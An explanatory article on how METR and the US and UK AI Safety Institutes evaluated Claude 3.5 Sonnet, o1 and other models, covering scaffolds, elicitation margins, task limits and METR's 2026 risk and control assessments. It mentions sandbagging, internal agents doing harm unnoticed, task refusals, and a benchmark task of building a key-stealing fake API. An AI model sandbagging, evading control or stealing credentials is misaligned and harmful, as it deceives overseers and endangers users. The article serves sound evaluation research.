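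Both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran in Modular, METR's basic scaffold, where the model writes one command at a time. o1 ran in a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe. At each step, the model writes a plan, three commands that follow the plan and three that don't use it. It then rates all six commands twice, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average rating. The choice of scaffold can make a large difference, as METR found with DeepSeek-V3. Modular was not enough to bring out that model's abilities, and it did significantly better in Triframe.

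This makes some comparisons more reliable than others. On HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks, the average success rate was 38% for the original Sonnet, 46% for the upgraded one and 54% for o1. The original had weeks of tuning and the upgraded model had little of its own, so any bias between them probably favours the original. The upgraded model's lead is therefore likely to be real, and may be larger than measured. Its gap with o1 is harder to interpret because nobody knows how it would have done with the extra work that o1 received, though some of that work only made up for o1's trouble with tools.

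One of the upgraded Sonnet's runs suggests how a setup can hinder a model. The model had to debug a small amount of Python code, and it first put its changes in the wrong place. It then tried several times to correct the file with sed, a command-line tool for editing text, but ended up with indentation errors and duplicated code. It finally succeeded by rewriting the whole file. A file-editing tool designed for agents might have prevented these problems.

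### Failures that were easy to fix

METR estimated that about 30% of the original Sonnet's failures were easy to fix. The model had solved about 40% of the tasks, so if every fix had led to a success, it would have solved about 58%. The real gain would probably have been smaller, because a model that gets past one problem can still fail at the next.

A critic and a METR researcher disagreed about what share of o1's failures were easy to fix. METR had classed about 70% of the failures it observed as spurious, meaning they did not seem to reflect a real limit on the model's abilities. The critic argued that fixing even some of them would be a big improvement, and that problems with the tool-use format should be very easy to fix. The researcher replied that METR used "spurious" broadly, and that many of these failures would need more than a small change to the scaffold. In experiments with earlier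 models, a little work had fixed about half of the spurious failures. If that held for o1, about 35% of its failures were easy to fix, close to the figure for the original Sonnet.

The researcher broadly agreed with the critic's larger worry that problems like these could lead testers to underestimate new models. A few days of work had substantially improved o1-preview's results, and other people's scaffolds had improved its coding further after its release. METR had also tested a version of o1 earlier than the one OpenAI released. These estimates are for other models, but the upgraded Sonnet had less tuning than either o1 or the original Sonnet, so a fair share of its failures may have been fixable too.

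### Leaving a margin

An audience member at Barnes's October 2024 talk asked how METR could be confident that a model scored below a danger threshold because it lacked dangerous abilities and not because METR had failed to elicit them. "Basically we can't," she answered. Her partial solution was to measure how much elicitation had improved earlier models' performance and leave at least that much margin below the threshold.

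Suppose a developer decides that it needs stronger protections once a model can do eight-hour tasks, and that good elicitation has typically made earlier models' time horizons four times as long. It should then strengthen its protections when a new model's measured time horizon reaches two hours. This method could underestimate the new model, because elicitation may improve it more than it improved earlier ones. Barnes said the effect of elicitation varies a lot, because some models already work well with a standard setup while others need a different format.

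Barnes distinguished between obvious faults and improvements that take a lot of skilled work. A model might refuse a task on ethical grounds, use the wrong format for its commands, or submit an answer very early without checking it. Anyone who reads the transcripts can spot these faults and often fix them quickly, and she considered fixing them a top priority. She was more willing to accept that a research team might raise a score by 30% through fine-tuning or a very good idea. METR couldn't reproduce that much work, and the need for it would still be a real barrier for, say, a terrorist group that had stolen the model.

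That barrier is less reassuring when AI researchers are using the model. A developer has skilled staff, computing power and full access to its own model, so it can do the work METR couldn't. Barnes's argument is therefore stronger for the risk of theft and misuse by outsiders than for the risk that a company uses its models to speed up AI development.

She also said she felt "pretty fine" about models that could do less than a person can do in a day. If a model couldn't pursue a goal coherently for a day, most dangerous scenarios would be much less likely, unless it had some extraordinary narrow skill. She thought this probably held for tasks of up to several weeks too, but wasn't sure.

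By this standard, the upgraded Sonnet had a wide margin on general tasks. Its time horizon was about 20 minutes and would have to grow more than 20-fold to reach an eight-hour day. Nothing METR reported about elicitation suggests a gain that large. The margin was narrower on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, especially when METR counted the best of 16 short attempts.

### Limits of the tasks and the human times

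Even a perfect setup would only show how well a model does on METR's tasks, which are less messy than real work. Kwa and colleagues note that automatic scoring leaves less room for open-ended problems and judgment, and that few tasks penalize a single mistake. The files and programs the agent works on mostly change only when the agent changes them. METR also made some tasks, such as setting up a web server, much cleaner than their real equivalents.

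Weak elicitation makes scores too low, but clean tasks can make a model look more useful than it is. One real task from METR's own code was to write simple comments across 10 Python files. It took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the upgraded Sonnet failed in all 11 attempts. Nobody knows the size of either error, so they can't be assumed to cancel out.

The human times are also still rough. Nguyen and Fithian report that in the current version of the suite, METR typically had about four human attempts per task and used an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks. Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the people who attempted the tasks. It should have been about eight hours, because METR paid them for up to eight hours per task, but it was only about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues blame this mainly on the payment scheme, which encouraged people to guess quickly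 or give up and move on to another task.

They also watched recordings of 50 human attempts. On tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Many of the tasks the upgraded Sonnet could do were about this short, so their times partly measure how long it takes to get started rather than how hard the work is.

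METR's tests also assumed that the models were not sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly to hide what they can do. In its report on DeepSeek-V3, published 12 days after the Sonnet report and based on much the same tasks, METR acknowledged that its tests were not robust to sandbagging and that it had not checked whether the model could misrepresent its abilities. More attempts or a better scaffold would not necessarily reveal sandbagging, so a margin based on past elicitation gains would not cover this risk. METR's acknowledgement is not evidence that either model sandbagged.

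### The government institutes' tests

Unlike METR, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes optimized their agents particularly for the two Sonnets. They chose this as the cautious option because it made them less likely to miss a jump in the new model's abilities, but it may have exaggerated the Sonnets' lead over other companies' models.

To test software and AI development, the US institute used nine of the 13 tasks in MLAgentBench, a public set of machine-learning problems. One task is to train a program to identify marine life in underwater photographs. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 60 messages per attempt. A score of 0% meant no improvement on a simple starting solution. A score of 100% meant matching the best human result on a public leaderboard, or getting the highest possible score if there was no leaderboard. The agents couldn't submit until they had used a third of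 their messages, which prevented one of the obvious faults Barnes described.

The UK institute measured how often the model succeeded on 14 groups of tasks. Individual tasks took a person anywhere from a minute to several hours. The institute adapted just over half of the groups from METR's tasks and took most of its figures for how long people take from METR, so its results are not fully independent evidence.

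| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Original Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLAgentBench, average score (US) | 57.3% | 46.2% | 22.5% |
| Software engineering, success rate (UK) | 66% | 64% | 48% |
| Machine learning, success rate (UK) | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| General reasoning, success rate (UK) | 47% | 29% | 35% |

The upgraded Sonnet came first in all four rows, but its lead over the original was mostly small. The 11-point difference on MLAgentBench was not statistically significant. (The best comparison model's score is 48% in the institutes' summary but 46.2% in their detailed results.) In software engineering, the two Sonnets were almost level overall but differed widely on individual tasks. The upgraded model succeeded 95% of the time at debugging small software libraries, compared with 60% for the original. On a task to build a fake copy of Anthropic's API that steals users' access keys, the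 upgraded model succeeded 20% of the time and the original 50%.

UK staff also read some of the upgraded model's runs. On a task to remove duplicates from a million pairs of sentences, it tried a wider variety of solutions than the other models, but it didn't test its programs on a small part of the data or measure which steps were slow. It often went straight to a plausible solution instead of experimenting first. Better instructions might have fixed some of this, so it is hard to say how much of it was due to the model's limits.

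In its cybersecurity tests, the US institute checked whether its limit on messages had held the model back. Cutting the limit from 100 messages to 50 lowered the upgraded Sonnet's success rate by less than 1%, so raising it above 100 would probably have helped only a little. This check did not measure the effect of better tools or prompts. The institutes had limited time with the model and expected users to find techniques that the institutes had missed. They warned readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether the model was safe to release.

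### METR's risk assessments in 2026

By 2026, METR was also assessing how AI companies use and control their models internally. Its current proposal, set out by METR on its risk-assessment page, has three parts:

- Alignment: what incidents inside the company show about its models' behaviour, and whether training might be hiding evidence of something worse.
- Control: whether the company's internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
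- AI R&D acceleration: how much AI automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company.

The first two parts can provide evidence of safety even when a model is highly capable. METR needs such evidence now that its tasks no longer put a useful upper limit on estimates of the strongest models' abilities. METR still evaluates individual models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, but it has also carried out two broader risk assessments, one in February and March and one from August to October.

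The methods for this work are less settled than those for scoring tasks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) called the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent". She noted that companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. In her view, it is difficult to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

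METR's access has varied too. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. For a second review, published on 5 November, Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether they mattered to the findings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
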